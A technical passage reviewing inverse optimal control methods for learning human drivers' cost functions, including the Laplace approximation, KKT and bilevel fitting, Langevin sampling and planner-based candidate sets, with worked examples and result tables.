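The first term penalises a slope in the cost at the recorded trajectory. The quadratic approximation has its minimum at u − H⁻¹g, where the cost is ½ gᵀH⁻¹g lower than at the recorded trajectory. The second term favours high curvature, so that even small departures from the recorded trajectory would raise the cost sharply. The best weights therefore put the recorded trajectory close to a sharp minimum of the cost, which corresponds to a sharp peak in probability.

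Evaluating the formula requires only the derivatives of the features at the recorded trajectory. If the cost is linear in the weights, g and H are weighted sums of the features' gradients and Hessians, which the algorithm can compute once and reuse. Many earlier methods had to solve the forward problem again for every set of weights they tried. In the linear case, the approximate log-likelihood is also concave in the weights wherever H is positive definite, meaning that the cost curves upwards in every direction. An optimiser therefore cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

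### Two recordings of the same driver

In the one-second example, the driver's cost is w₁(a − 5)² + w₂a². Suppose an observer records accelerations of 0.8 and 1.2 m/s² on two occasions. With weights of 1 and 4, the gradient at a = 0.8 is 2(0.8 − 5) + 8(0.8) = −2, and the second derivative is 2(1 + 4) = 10. The lowest-cost acceleration is therefore 2/10 = 0.2 m/s² higher, at 1 m/s². The slope penalty is ½ × 4/10 = 0.2. The recording at 1.2 is equally far from the minimum, so it has the same penalty.

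Multiplying both weights by the same factor leaves the best acceleration at 1 m/s² but changes both terms of the likelihood:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Slope penalty | ½ log H | Log-density of each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| (2.5, 10) | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| (10, 40) | 2.0 | 2.30 | −0.62 |

The middle row is the maximum. The mean of the recordings fixes the ratio of the weights at 4, and the spread of the recordings fixes the weights' scale. The recordings lie 0.2 m/s² on either side of the mean, so their variance is 0.04. The model's variance is 1/(2(w₁ + w₂)), so w₁ + w₂ must be 12.5 to match. The Laplace approximation is exact here because the cost is quadratic.

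In general, if the weights have the right ratios, the best factor to multiply them by is the number of recorded control values divided by the sum of gᵀH⁻¹g over the recordings. Starting from (1, 4), this is 2/(0.4 + 0.4) = 2.5. With only one recording, at exactly 1 m/s², the gradient would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Larger weights would always fit better, so the scale would go to infinity. This is unlikely with a real four-second recording, because ten weights can rarely cancel the slope in 80 directions at once. It can easily happen if a researcher generates artificial trajectories by minimising a cost built from the same features.

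### Why local optimality is enough

The formula contains no information about trajectories far from the recorded one. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow lorry, and under some candidate weights the cost of overtaking is 3 units lower. If the cost valleys around the two options are equally wide, the exact maximum-entropy model gives staying behind a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. Fitting that model would shift the weights to make slow driving more attractive. The Laplace approximation ignores the overtaking valley, so its fit depends only on how well the driver followed the lorry.

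This is an advantage if the driver did not notice the gap or had a reason that the features leave out. Levine and Koltun tested the idea on a simulated navigation task in which they knew the true reward, a central peak surrounded by four pits. From examples that were only locally optimal, their method learned a reward that led to the correct behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, run on a grid, failed to do so no matter how many examples it received. However, if drivers do choose well among distant alternatives, the local method discards information about the cost. For example, staying in lane might reveal a strong dislike of lane changes, but a method can detect this only if it compares staying in lane with changing lanes.

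### Longer trajectories and costs that curve the wrong way

Computing H⁻¹g directly takes work proportional to the cube of the number of controls, so going from four seconds to eight multiplies the work by eight. Levine and Koltun reduce this by linearising the dynamics around the recording. They split the Hessian into three parts:

H = H_u + J Hₓ Jᵀ + R

H_u is the direct curvature of the cost with respect to the controls, and Hₓ is its curvature with respect to the states. J contains the derivative of every state with respect to every control. R accounts for how these derivatives change with the controls. For example, an extra degree of steering moves a car further sideways if the driver has also accelerated.

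Dropping R is equivalent to treating the dynamics as linear near the recording. This changes only the curvature, and the gradient remains exact. Each step's cost depends only on that step's state and control, so H_u and Hₓ consist of small separate blocks, one per time step. The algorithm can then solve for H⁻¹g in two passes along the trajectory, in time proportional to its length. Levine and Koltun got similar results without linearisation in their robot-arm and navigation tests, and they consider that version practical for trajectories of moderate length. A feature such as jerk, which compares two successive accelerations, fits this scheme only if the researcher adds the previous acceleration to the state.

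A second difficulty is that the initial weights may produce a cost that curves downwards at a recorded trajectory. The Gaussian integral is then infinite, and log |H| may be undefined. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is the identity matrix at every recorded trajectory. The feature acts like a penalty of ½‖δ‖² on departing from the recorded controls. The algorithm doubles the feature's weight until every Hessian is positive definite. For example, if the lowest curvature is −3, a weight that starts at 1 doubles twice, to 4.

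The dummy feature's weight must reach zero by the end of the fitting, because the feature makes every recording look like a deliberate optimum. But if the weight falls too quickly, the Hessians become nearly singular and the calculation unstable. Levine and Koltun use an augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of maximisation problems while gradually adjusting a penalty on the weight. The penalty becomes ten times stronger whenever a round fails to reduce the weight, and the series ends when the weight reaches zero.

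### Three driving styles in a simulator

Levine and Koltun also tested the method on people driving a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. They used sixteen 13-second examples of each of three driving styles: aggressive (cutting in front of other cars), evasive (driving fast but keeping clear of other cars) and tailgating (following closely). The features were speed, deviation from the lane centres, and bell curves covering the areas in front of, behind and beside the other cars. A Gaussian process, which interpolates smoothly between learned values at points on the example trajectories, turned these features into a reward. The test therefore shows what the likelihood formula can do with a flexible reward, but it produced no linear weights.

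Levine and Koltun had no true reward to check the learned rewards against, so they compared trajectories that were optimal under the learned rewards with human drives held out of training. Both sets of trajectories started from the same states. "Close behind" and "close in front" mean within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Trajectory | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
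|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun describe the statistics as similar, which is fair for the aggressive driver and for the evasive driver's speed. However, the learned evasive driver spent 60% longer close behind other cars than the human did. The fit is worse for the tailgater, where the learned driver was 15% slower than the human and never spent time close in front of another car. This is probably because the human sometimes overtook one car to follow another, whereas the learned driver stayed behind the same car. A method that uses only small variations of each trajectory would have trouble learning when to overtake.

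The test shows that the method can distinguish three exaggerated styles. It is weaker evidence that the method predicts trajectories accurately, because two trajectories can have the same average speed and the same time near other cars but still be far apart at any given moment.

### Fitting without a probability model

An older approach uses only the condition that the slope is zero at a minimum. If g_k is the gradient of the k-th feature at the recorded controls, a driver who minimises the cost exactly satisfies

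w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_K g_K = 0

Real recordings never satisfy this exactly, so the researcher looks for the weights that minimize the left-hand side. Setting every weight to zero would always reach that minimum, so the researcher must fix the scale in advance, for example by setting one weight to 1, as Obermayer and Muckler did.

With noisy data, the choice of how to normalise the weights affects their fitted ratio. For the accelerations of 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², minimising the sum of squared slopes with w₁ = 1 gives a ratio w₂/w₁ of 3.81. Fixing w₂ = 1 gives 4.05, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives exactly 4. The Laplace likelihood does not have this problem, because it divides the squared slope by the curvature and determines the scale from the data.

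Drivers also face limits, and at a limit the slope need not be zero. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the rule to this case by allowing a nonzero slope only where reducing the cost further would mean crossing an active limit. Suppose the car in the example cannot accelerate at more than 1 m/s², and the driver accelerates at that limit. The observer can conclude only that the driver did not prefer a lower acceleration, so w₂ is at most 4w₁. A method that ignored the limit would give w₂ = 4w₁.

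Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) group KKT methods with those based on two other ways of stating optimality, Pontryagin's minimum principle and the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. They consider all these methods generally limited to estimating simple parameters of a cost whose form is partly known. A researcher who already has a list of features needs only to estimate such parameters, so noise is the greater concern. Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (*Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, 2019) warn that methods with a deterministic objective may perform worse when the data are noisy or the demonstrations suboptimal.

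They instead describe a driver by a set of requirements, such as keeping to the lane centre or holding a target speed, and by how far the driver tolerates departures from each. They model these departures as Gaussian and estimate their variances by maximum likelihood. A weight of w on a squared departure corresponds to a variance of 1/(2w), so a smaller variance means a larger weight. Menner and colleagues tried this with four people in a driving simulator, one of them trained as a professional test driver. The results suggested that both the variances and the requirements differ from person to person, but four drivers are too few to estimate how much people differ in general.

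### Fitting the prediction itself

Bilevel fitting measures the error in the predicted trajectory rather than the slope of the cost. An inner problem finds the trajectory that minimises the cost for given weights, and an outer problem adjusts the weights to bring that trajectory as close as possible to the recorded one. In the one-second example, the outer problem minimises the squared distance between the recordings and 5w₁/(w₁ + w₂). This gives a ratio of 4 however the researcher fixes the scale.

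*An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for Trajectory Prediction of Autonomous Race Cars* (Reiter, Messerer and colleagues, 2022) applies this method in Roborace, a competition in which a real driverless car raced against virtual opponents. Software drove those opponents, and they did not react to other cars, so the results do not show how well the method predicts human drivers.

The inner problem predicts an opponent's speed along a path that blends into the ideal racing line. It rewards distance covered, penalises squared acceleration and squared jerk, and limits speed and acceleration. The weight on distance is fixed at 1 to set the scale, which leaves two weights to learn. A separate optimisation estimates the acceleration limits from the opponent's recorded accelerations.

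Solving the inner problem for every trial pair of weights would be slow. Reiter and colleagues instead add its KKT conditions to the outer problem as constraints, so that one solver finds the weights and the trajectory together. One of these conditions requires each limit either to be active or to have no influence on the solution, and solvers handle such either-or conditions badly. The team starts with a relaxed version and uses a penalty to push the relaxation towards zero, because too loose a version can produce wrong weights. The constraints also guarantee only a point of zero slope, which need not be a minimum, although the team did not find that this mattered much in practice.

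Fitting the weights took half a second on average and 6.2 seconds at worst. The solver failed in 5% of runs, compared with 0.2% for prediction with fixed weights. On recorded data, the method was clearly more accurate than assuming constant speed along the same path, except over short horizons, where the two were about equal. In simulation, fitting the weights improved predictions six and eight seconds ahead more than fitting the limits did. Reiter and colleagues attribute this to the moderate starting weights, which were a poor match for the aggressive opponents. The gain over well-chosen fixed weights would therefore probably be smaller. The weights took about 200 seconds to settle, which is acceptable on a racetrack, but a car on a public road usually has another vehicle in view for much less time.

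### A guarantee for systems with noise

None of these methods comes with a proof that more data will lead to the right cost under general nonlinear dynamics with noise. Wang and colleagues provided one in their 2025 work on consistent inverse optimal control. An estimator is consistent if its error vanishes as the amount of data grows. They assume that the expert minimises the expected sum of all future costs, with later costs discounted by a factor α per step. Let c(x, u) be the cost of one step and V(x) the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. The quantity

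ψ(x, u) = c(x, u) + α E[V(next state)] − V(x)

is then the extra cost of taking action u in state x instead of the best action. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others.

The method chooses the weights and a function V to minimise the average of ψ over the recorded actions, while keeping ψ non-negative for every possible state and action. The integral of ψ over all states and actions must also be at least 1, which excludes the trivial solution in which every action is equally good. Since ψ is linear in both the weights and V, the problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Wang and colleagues approximate the functions by polynomials to make the problem finite. They prove that, as the polynomial degree and the number of recordings grow, the recorded behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost. The weights converge to the true ones only if the true ones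 are unique up to scale.

The proof assumes that the researcher knows the features and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also assumes that the recordings are independent and that their starting states cover the whole range of possible states. Traffic recordings are far from meeting the last condition, because almost none of them start with a driver heading for a barrier at full speed.

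The theory also assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. A driver who accelerates at 0.8 m/s² one day and 1.2 m/s² the next in the same state violates this assumption. The noise in this theory comes from the dynamics, whereas in the maximum-entropy model it comes from the driver.

The computation would also be demanding for traffic. A degree-8 polynomial for ψ in four state variables and two controls has 3,003 coefficients. Adding a second car's four state variables raises the number to 43,758. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a linear system, a temperature controller and an inverted pendulum, but not on driving.

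### Where the Laplace approximation goes wrong

Noise in the recordings makes the fitted weights too small, even when the cost is exactly quadratic, whereas smoothing makes them too large. If the driver's own variation and the sensor errors each have a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², the errors double the variance to 0.08 and lower the fitted weights from (2.5, 10) to about (1.25, 5). When the cost isn't quadratic, noise can also give the curvature the wrong sign.

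Levine and Koltun note that numerical differences can replace missing formulas for the derivatives of smooth features, but numerical differences do not help with a feature that jumps. If a feature changes from 0 to 1 as a car crosses a lane marking, a difference over 1 cm gives a slope of 100 per metre, and a difference over 1 mm gives 1,000. Plain distance from the lane centre causes a different problem. It has a kink at the centre and no curvature of its own elsewhere, so it adds almost nothing to H.

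Xu and colleagues object more broadly that the approximation's accuracy is questionable when the cost function is complex, and give this as a reason for sampling trajectories instead. A simple example supports this objection. Suppose a driver tolerates small offsets y from the lane centre but strongly dislikes large ones, so that the cost is wy⁴. The exact maximum-likelihood weight is 1/(4m), where m is the average of y⁴ in the recordings. For the Laplace approximation, g = 4wy³ and H = 12wy², and maximising the approximate likelihood gives 3/(4m). This estimate is three times too large, and more data does not correct the error. The model would predict offsets about 24% smaller than the driver's real ones. If a recording lay exactly on the lane centre, H would be zero and the approximation would assign zero probability density to that position, although it is the most probable one.

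The approximation is exact when the cost is quadratic and the dynamics are linear, and many driving features are squares of speeds and accelerations. It is also accurate when a driver's trajectory varies little compared with the distance over which the cost's curvature changes. For example, Khakpour and colleagues use a bell-shaped penalty to keep vehicles apart. When two cars are 6 m apart, the penalty's curvature changes by about 7% if the gap grows by 0.3 m, but by more than half if it grows by 2 m. The approximation is therefore more trustworthy for steady lane keeping than for merging, where gaps change quickly and the driver may have two distinct options.

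## Fitting the weights by comparing recorded and generated trajectories

Researchers can also generate whole trajectories, compare their features with those of the recordings, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. These methods replace the integral in Z with an average or a sum over the generated trajectories. Unlike methods that approximate the cost around each recorded trajectory, they need no Hessian.

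### The learning rule

For a linear cost, the log-probability of the recorded controls u is −w₁φ₁(u) − … − w_Kφ_K(u) − log Z. Raising the weight w_k changes the k-th term at the rate −φ_k(u). It also changes Z:

∂(log Z)/∂w_k = (1/Z) ∫ −φ_k(v) exp(−C(v)) dv = −E[φ_k]

The last step holds because exp(−C(v))/Z is the model's probability density, so the integral is the average of the feature over the model's trajectories. Putting the two parts together gives

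∂(log p(u))/∂w_k = E[φ_k] − φ_k(u)

The gradient is the average feature value under the model minus the recorded value. If the model's trajectories contain more hard acceleration than the recorded one, the gradient for that feature is positive, and raising its weight makes the recording more probable. The weights stop changing when the two values match. For a cost that is not linear in its parameters, such as a neural network, the derivative of the cost with respect to each parameter replaces the feature.

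Suppose a driver has only three options, and the observer records the driver taking option 2. Feature 1 measures hard acceleration, and feature 2 measures how far the car stays below its desired speed. Their weights start at (1, 0.5).

| Candidate | Features | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accelerates hard | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
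| B: accelerates moderately (recorded) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| C: stays slow | (0, 4) | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The model's average features are (0.79, 2.03) and the recorded ones are (1, 1), so the gradient is (−0.21, 1.03). The model assigns too high a probability to staying slow. A step of 0.5 times the gradient changes the weights to (0.89, 1.01), which increases the cost function's value for staying slow and raises the probability of the recorded option from 0.59 to 0.77.

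Further steps would push this probability towards 1 and the weights towards infinity, because a single recording contains no evidence that the driver ever does anything else. If ten recordings contained B eight times and A and C once each, both weights would settle at about 1.04. With few recordings, researchers usually penalize large weights to stop this growth.

Xu and colleagues estimate the average from random draws instead of computing it exactly at every step, and report that a small number of draws per recording is enough. With one draw in the example, the estimated gradient is (3, −1) if the draw is A, zero if it is B and (−1, 3) if it is C. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to exactly the true gradient, (−0.21, 1.03), so their errors cancel over many updates.

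### Drawing trajectories with Langevin sampling

Nobody can list all the ways of driving for four seconds. Xu and colleagues therefore draw control sequences from p(u) by Langevin sampling, which starts from some sequence u₀ and repeats the update

uₛ₊₁ = uₛ − (δ²/2) C′(uₛ) + δzₛ

Here s counts the sampling steps, δ is the step size, and C′ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the controls. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise to every control. The gradient term moves the sequence towards lower cost, and the noise keeps it from settling at the minimum. With enough small steps, the algorithm produces sequences with probability density proportional to exp(−C).

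The gradient has to include the effect of each control on every later state. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an extra 1 m/s² in the first of 40 steps raises all later speeds by 0.1 m/s and leaves the car 0.39 m further along at the end. The same extra acceleration in the second-to-last step moves the final position by only 0.01 m. *Back-propagation through time* computes all 80 derivatives in one pass from the last step to the first. At each step, it uses the chain rule to carry the already computed effect on later costs back through the vehicle dynamics.

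Xu and colleagues begin by holding the driver's last recorded steering and acceleration constant, then run 64 Langevin steps on the changes to these controls. A full prediction takes about a tenth of a second. They cap every change at 0.1 in their normalised units because very large gradients sometimes produced controls that made the vehicle model fail. If the cap also applies to the noise, it truncates about a third of the random moves when δ is 0.1, and the samples no longer follow p(u) exactly.

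The step size matters a great deal, as the earlier one-second example shows. With weights of 1 and 4, the derivative of the cost is 10(a − 1), and the correct distribution has a mean of 1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.32. Running 64 Langevin steps from a = 0 gives the following results.

| Step size δ | Mean after 64 steps | Standard deviation after 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
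| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | None: the values swing ever more widely | None |

Steps that are too small leave the samples near the starting point, and steps that are too large spread them too widely or make them diverge. Xu and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.02 to 0.2 with 2 to 64 steps. More steps reduced the prediction error at every step size, but by less and less. They chose 64 steps and a step size of 0.1, although their description of the experimental setup gives a step size of 0.2.

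### Good samples from a wrong cost

If the sampling stops too early, the learning rule can still match the recorded features, but with the wrong weights. Suppose the driver's true weights are (1, 4) and the algorithm uses 64 steps of size 0.05, starting from zero. With the true weights, the samples would average 0.55 m/s² instead of the recorded 1 m/s². The algorithm therefore changes the weights to about (1.60, 1.66), where the unfinished samples match the recorded mean and spread. Predictions made with the same 64 steps are then perfect. But the learned cost has its minimum at 2.45 m/s², so a planner that minimised it would accelerate more than twice as hard as the driver.

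*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) shows a related effect on simple artificial distributions. After training with 100 sampling steps of size 0.01, far too small for data with a standard deviation of 0.15, the samples resembled the true distribution, but the learned density was much too concentrated. Training with 500 larger steps and chains that carried over from one update to the next avoided the problem. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) uses the effect deliberately, keeping the short sampler and discarding the learned cost (or energy) function.

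That trade-off is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but poor for someone who wants to know what the driver prefers or who plans to minimise the cost with different software. The samplers may not have fully converged in the driving experiments, since doubling the steps from 32 to 64 still reduced Xu and colleagues' error from 0.672 m to 0.636 m. They recommend using the same number and size of steps in testing as in training, which would also make sense if the weights had partly adapted to the sampler.

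### Using only the best trajectory

Without the noise, Langevin sampling becomes gradient descent, which looks for the trajectory with the lowest cost. The learning rule then compares the features of this trajectory with those of the recorded one. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard took this approach in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), which Wu and colleagues use as a baseline.

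Xu and colleagues tested it with two optimisers, gradient descent with 64 steps and the *iterative linear quadratic regulator* (iLQR). iLQR approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around the current trajectory, solves this problem exactly, and repeats around the solution. It needed about 30 rounds on average. Langevin sampling predicted somewhat more accurately than either optimiser on both of their data sets. Xu and colleagues suggest that its noise helps it leave poor local minima, and that sampling also follows the likelihood gradient more faithfully.

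The optimisation method can be justified in two ways. The first is feature matching. When learning converges, the optimised trajectories have the same average features as the recorded ones, even though the method does not model how much drivers vary. The second is adversarial. Let V be the average cost of the optimised trajectories minus the average cost of the recorded ones. The optimiser lowers V by finding trajectories with lower cost, and the weight update raises V by reducing the cost of the recorded trajectories relative to the optimised ones. Learning has succeeded when the optimiser can no longer find a trajectory with a lower cost than the driver's.

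In the three-candidate example, B already has the lowest cost with weights of (1, 0.5), so the gradient is zero and learning stops immediately, whereas the sampling method would continue. B has the lowest cost for any weights whose ratio lies between 1/3 and 3, and learning from the lowest-cost trajectory alone does not distinguish between them. Real trajectories vary continuously, which usually narrows this range, but the scale of the weights stays undetermined.

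The lack of scale becomes a practical problem when the recordings are noisy. An exact optimiser always finds a trajectory whose cost is no higher than that of the recorded one, so V is never positive and reaches its maximum of 0 when all the weights are zero. For recorded accelerations of 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², the weights (1, 4) give a predicted acceleration of 1 m/s², which is the correct average, but the gradient is still (−0.04, −0.04). The mean of the recorded squares is slightly larger than the square of the mean, so no single acceleration can match both features. If the algorithm kept running, it would shrink both weights towards zero. Fixing one weight or stopping early prevents this.

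The method also works poorly when drivers split between two options. If 60% of drivers overtake a lorry and 40% stay behind it, the best trajectory is always one or the other, and a tiny change in the weights can switch it. Sampling can represent the split with a cost difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, if the low-cost regions around the two options are equally wide.

### A fixed set of candidates from a motion planner

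Wu and colleagues generate all their trajectories before training starts. For each recording, a motion planner produces a set of candidates with the same start and goal, and the sum of exp(−C) over this set replaces Z. The learning rule is the same as in the three-candidate example, but with more candidates. Since the candidates never change, the algorithm computes their features once and then only recalculates their probabilities.

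The planner generates paths first and adds speeds later. It divides the road into a grid and treats each possible path as an elastic band running through a series of points. Each point's neighbours pull it towards them, obstacles push it away, and the lane centre attracts it. A graph search keeps the collision-free paths on which these forces stay below a threshold. For moving vehicles, the planner blocks the whole area they will sweep over during a short prediction period. The resulting paths have corners that no car could follow, so a simulated controller rounds them off by steering a car along each path while aiming at a point ahead.

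For each path, the planner computes the fastest speed profile that respects the limits on acceleration and braking. It then generates variations of this profile with cubic polynomials, on the assumption that people like to arrive quickly. If another car is approaching the same point, it does this once for passing first and once for yielding, so the set contains trajectories for both decisions.

The planner may produce many similar candidates and only a few unusual ones. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues divide the feature space into bins and resample so that each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. In free driving, resampling reduced the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions from 0.26 m to 0.21 m. For merging cars, it raised the distance from 0.067 m to 0.072 m, although the likelihood of the recorded trajectories improved in both cases. Binning also becomes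 impractical as features are added. Six features with five bins each give 15,625 bins, most of which would be empty.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler generator for the NGSIM highway data. They combine 11 target speeds, spanning 5 m/s either side of the current speed, with up to three lanes, and connect the current state to each target with a smooth polynomial. This gives about 30 candidates for each five-second scene. They justify the small set on the assumption that a driver imagines a few manoeuvres, judges their results and picks one. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a system for generating traffic scenarios, also estimates the normalising constant from a limited number of polynomial trajectories.

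### Training time and prediction time

Wu and colleagues timed their method against three others. One, from *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), trains its sampler together with the cost. Wu and colleagues' version of it uses neural networks for both the cost and the driving policy that produces the samples. The training sets contained 80 trajectories for free driving and 150 pairs for merging.

| Method | Free driving (minutes) | Merging (minutes) |
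|---|---|---|
| Fixed planner set | 6 | 5 |
| Guided cost learning | 40 | 30 |
| Laplace approximation | 60 | 90 |
| Repeated optimisation | 1,800 | 1,260 |

The planner generated all the candidates for a training set in about one minute. Repeated optimisation took 30 hours in the free-driving case because it solved a new trajectory problem for every recording each time the weights changed. Guided cost learning drew new samples in every round, and the Laplace method spent most of its time computing gradients and Hessians.

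These ratios depend heavily on the implementation. On Xu and colleagues' hardware, which included a graphics processor, each pass through the Massachusetts training data took about one minute with the Laplace method and three minutes with Langevin sampling. Both methods needed 40 passes, so training on a data set of 44,000 trajectories took roughly 40 minutes with the Laplace method and two hours with Langevin sampling. The Laplace method is therefore not inherently slow, but repeated optimisation will be slow whenever each optimisation takes long.

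A planner-based method saves less time during prediction, because it must generate new candidates for every scene. Khakpour and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' method to their intersections in Washington. Their candidates follow the lane route at various sideways offsets, and their speed profiles include stopping, waiting and moving off again. When the model knew only each vehicle's route, predicting all the vehicles in a case took a median of 8.1 seconds, about as long as the driving itself. Their proposed alternative, a differential game, took 2.1 seconds.

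In Huang and colleagues' experiments, generating and evaluating candidate trajectories also took up most of the training time. This took about 30 seconds per scene, or about 17.5 of the 18 minutes needed to learn one driver's weights from 35 recordings. Each candidate has to run through a traffic simulation in which the surrounding cars may brake, so even simple polynomials are slow to evaluate.

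### Why the candidates must cover the alternatives

The learning rule compares the driver's choice with the options in the set, so a missing option can change the result. If the planner in the three-candidate example fails to generate C, the slow option, the gradient at the same weights becomes (0.23, −0.08), which has the wrong sign in both components. The algorithm then adjusts the weights as if its model accelerated too hard, because no option in the set is slower than the driver's trajectory. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) calls generating a representative set of non-optimal trajectories a key challenge for such methods.

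Duplicates cause a different error. If the planner generates C twice, the gradient changes from (−0.21, 1.03) to (−0.42, 1.55), although the driver's real options are the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's choices respond to duplicates in this way. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a small grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The standard model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

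Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each option's exp(−C) by a measure of how many options are similar to it. This predicts no change from 47.5%, which is much closer to the result, though with only 37 people in the second group the test could not have detected a small effect. Wu and colleagues' re-distribution draws on this work. Choosing among routes on a screen differs greatly from steering a car, but in driving too, a model should not rate a manoeuvre as more likely just because the planner happens to produce more variations of it.

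The recorded trajectory may also be missing from the set. If the set contains only A and C, the formula gives the recorded option B a "probability" of 0.223/(0.018 + 0.135), or about 1.45. Larger weights raise this number without limit. Adding the recorded trajectory to the sum in the denominator keeps the value below 1. Wu and colleagues do this when they evaluate their models, but their training formula sums only over the generated candidates, so a penalty on the weights must keep them finite.

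Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with jerk. Their polynomial candidates were smooth, but the recorded trajectories were still noisy after filtering. If the recorded jerk is higher than that of every candidate, the gradient for jerk is negative whatever the weights are, and the weight falls until the driver appears to prefer jerky driving. They solved this by replacing each recorded trajectory with a polynomial that has the same start and end conditions. This makes the comparison fair but also removes any real hesitation or correction in the middle of the five seconds.

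Even a fair comparison is coarse because there are so few candidates. In their scheme, target speeds that differ by 1 m/s lead to positions 2.5 m apart after five seconds. A driver who stays in the lane may therefore end up 1.25 m from the nearest candidate, and no choice of weights can reduce that error.

The choice of candidates also affects the scale of the weights. Suppose the cost is w times the sum of squared accelerations over 40 steps. If every acceleration can vary independently, as in Langevin sampling, the model's average for this sum is 20/w. If a planner generates only constant accelerations, evenly spread over a wide range, the average is 1/(2w). To match the same recording, the weight has to be 40 times larger in the first case, because jerky control sequences far outnumber smooth ones and the cost must make the jerky ones unlikely. Comfort weights from a planner-based method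 and from Langevin sampling are therefore not comparable, even for the same driver and features.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, avoid feature matching because two trajectories can have matching features without being close to each other. For example, a driver who brakes early and one who brakes late can have the same average deceleration. The researchers assign probabilities to planner candidates with the usual exponential formula, but choose the weights that minimise the expected distance between the selected candidate and the human trajectory. If A and C were 5 m and 3 m from the recorded trajectory, the expected distance at the starting weights would be about 1.3 m. This objective works even when no candidate matches the recording exactly. However, the expected distance is smallest when the nearest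 candidate has all the probability, so the fitted probabilities are a poor guide to how much drivers vary.

### Samplers that learn

If the probability q(u) with which a sampler generates each trajectory is known, *importance sampling* can correct for uneven coverage. It rewrites the normalising constant as

Z = ∫ exp(−C(u)) du = E_q[exp(−C(u))/q(u)]

where E_q is the average over generated trajectories. Dividing by q reduces the influence of trajectories that the sampler produces too often. In the example with the duplicate, C would count half each time, which restores the original gradient. The correction cannot help with trajectories that the sampler never generates. It also becomes erratic when a cheap trajectory is very rare, because the few samples of it receive enormous weights. For a planner that combines graph search, smoothing and several rounds of selection, q would be hard to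 calculate at all.

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains that the best sampler generates trajectories with probability proportional to exp(−C), the distribution the model is trying to represent. Guided cost learning approaches this distribution by alternating between improving the cost and retraining the sampler to match the new cost. It also includes the recorded trajectories in the estimate and bases the importance weights on an equal mixture of recorded and generated behaviour.

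Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to Langevin sampling. They train a small neural network, the trajectory generator, to supply good starting points. At each time step, the network receives the car's state, a description of the surroundings and some random numbers, and outputs steering and acceleration. The bicycle model turns these into the next state. Each round of training has four stages:

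1. The generator produces a trajectory for each recording.
2. A few Langevin steps improve it under the current cost.
3. The learning rule updates the weights using the difference between the improved and recorded trajectories.
4. The generator trains to output the improved controls directly.

In the next round, the Langevin steps start roughly where the previous ones ended, so a short run can build on many earlier runs instead of starting from constant steering and acceleration. Short runs would give the correct gradient if the generator's distribution came to match the model's. But if the generator favoured one manoeuvre, such as yielding, short runs might never reach the alternative.

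The table gives the average RMSE in metres for different numbers of Langevin steps. The last column gives the RMSE of the generator's output before Langevin steps improve it.

| Langevin steps | Without generator | With generator | Generator's output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.804 | 0.956 |
| 8 | 0.746 | 0.672 | 0.835 |
| 16 | 0.709 | 0.649 | 0.844 |
| 32 | 0.672 | 0.638 | 0.845 |
| 64 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.854 |

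Eight steps with the generator reach the same error, 0.672 m, as 32 steps without it. With 64 steps, the generator makes almost no difference, so it barely improves the best achievable accuracy. The generator's own trajectories are clearly worse than the improved ones in every row, so the learned cost still contributes information that the network does not capture. Training was no faster with the generator in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where a pass through the data took about three minutes either way. The generator saves time during prediction, which matters most when a car has to forecast dozens of vehicles several times a second.

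### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the features, the quality of the recordings and what the learned cost is for.

| Method | Suitable conditions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | Smooth features, clean recordings and steady driving; also drivers who may have overlooked a better option | Noise or a complex cost gives the wrong curvature, and the fit ignores distant alternatives |
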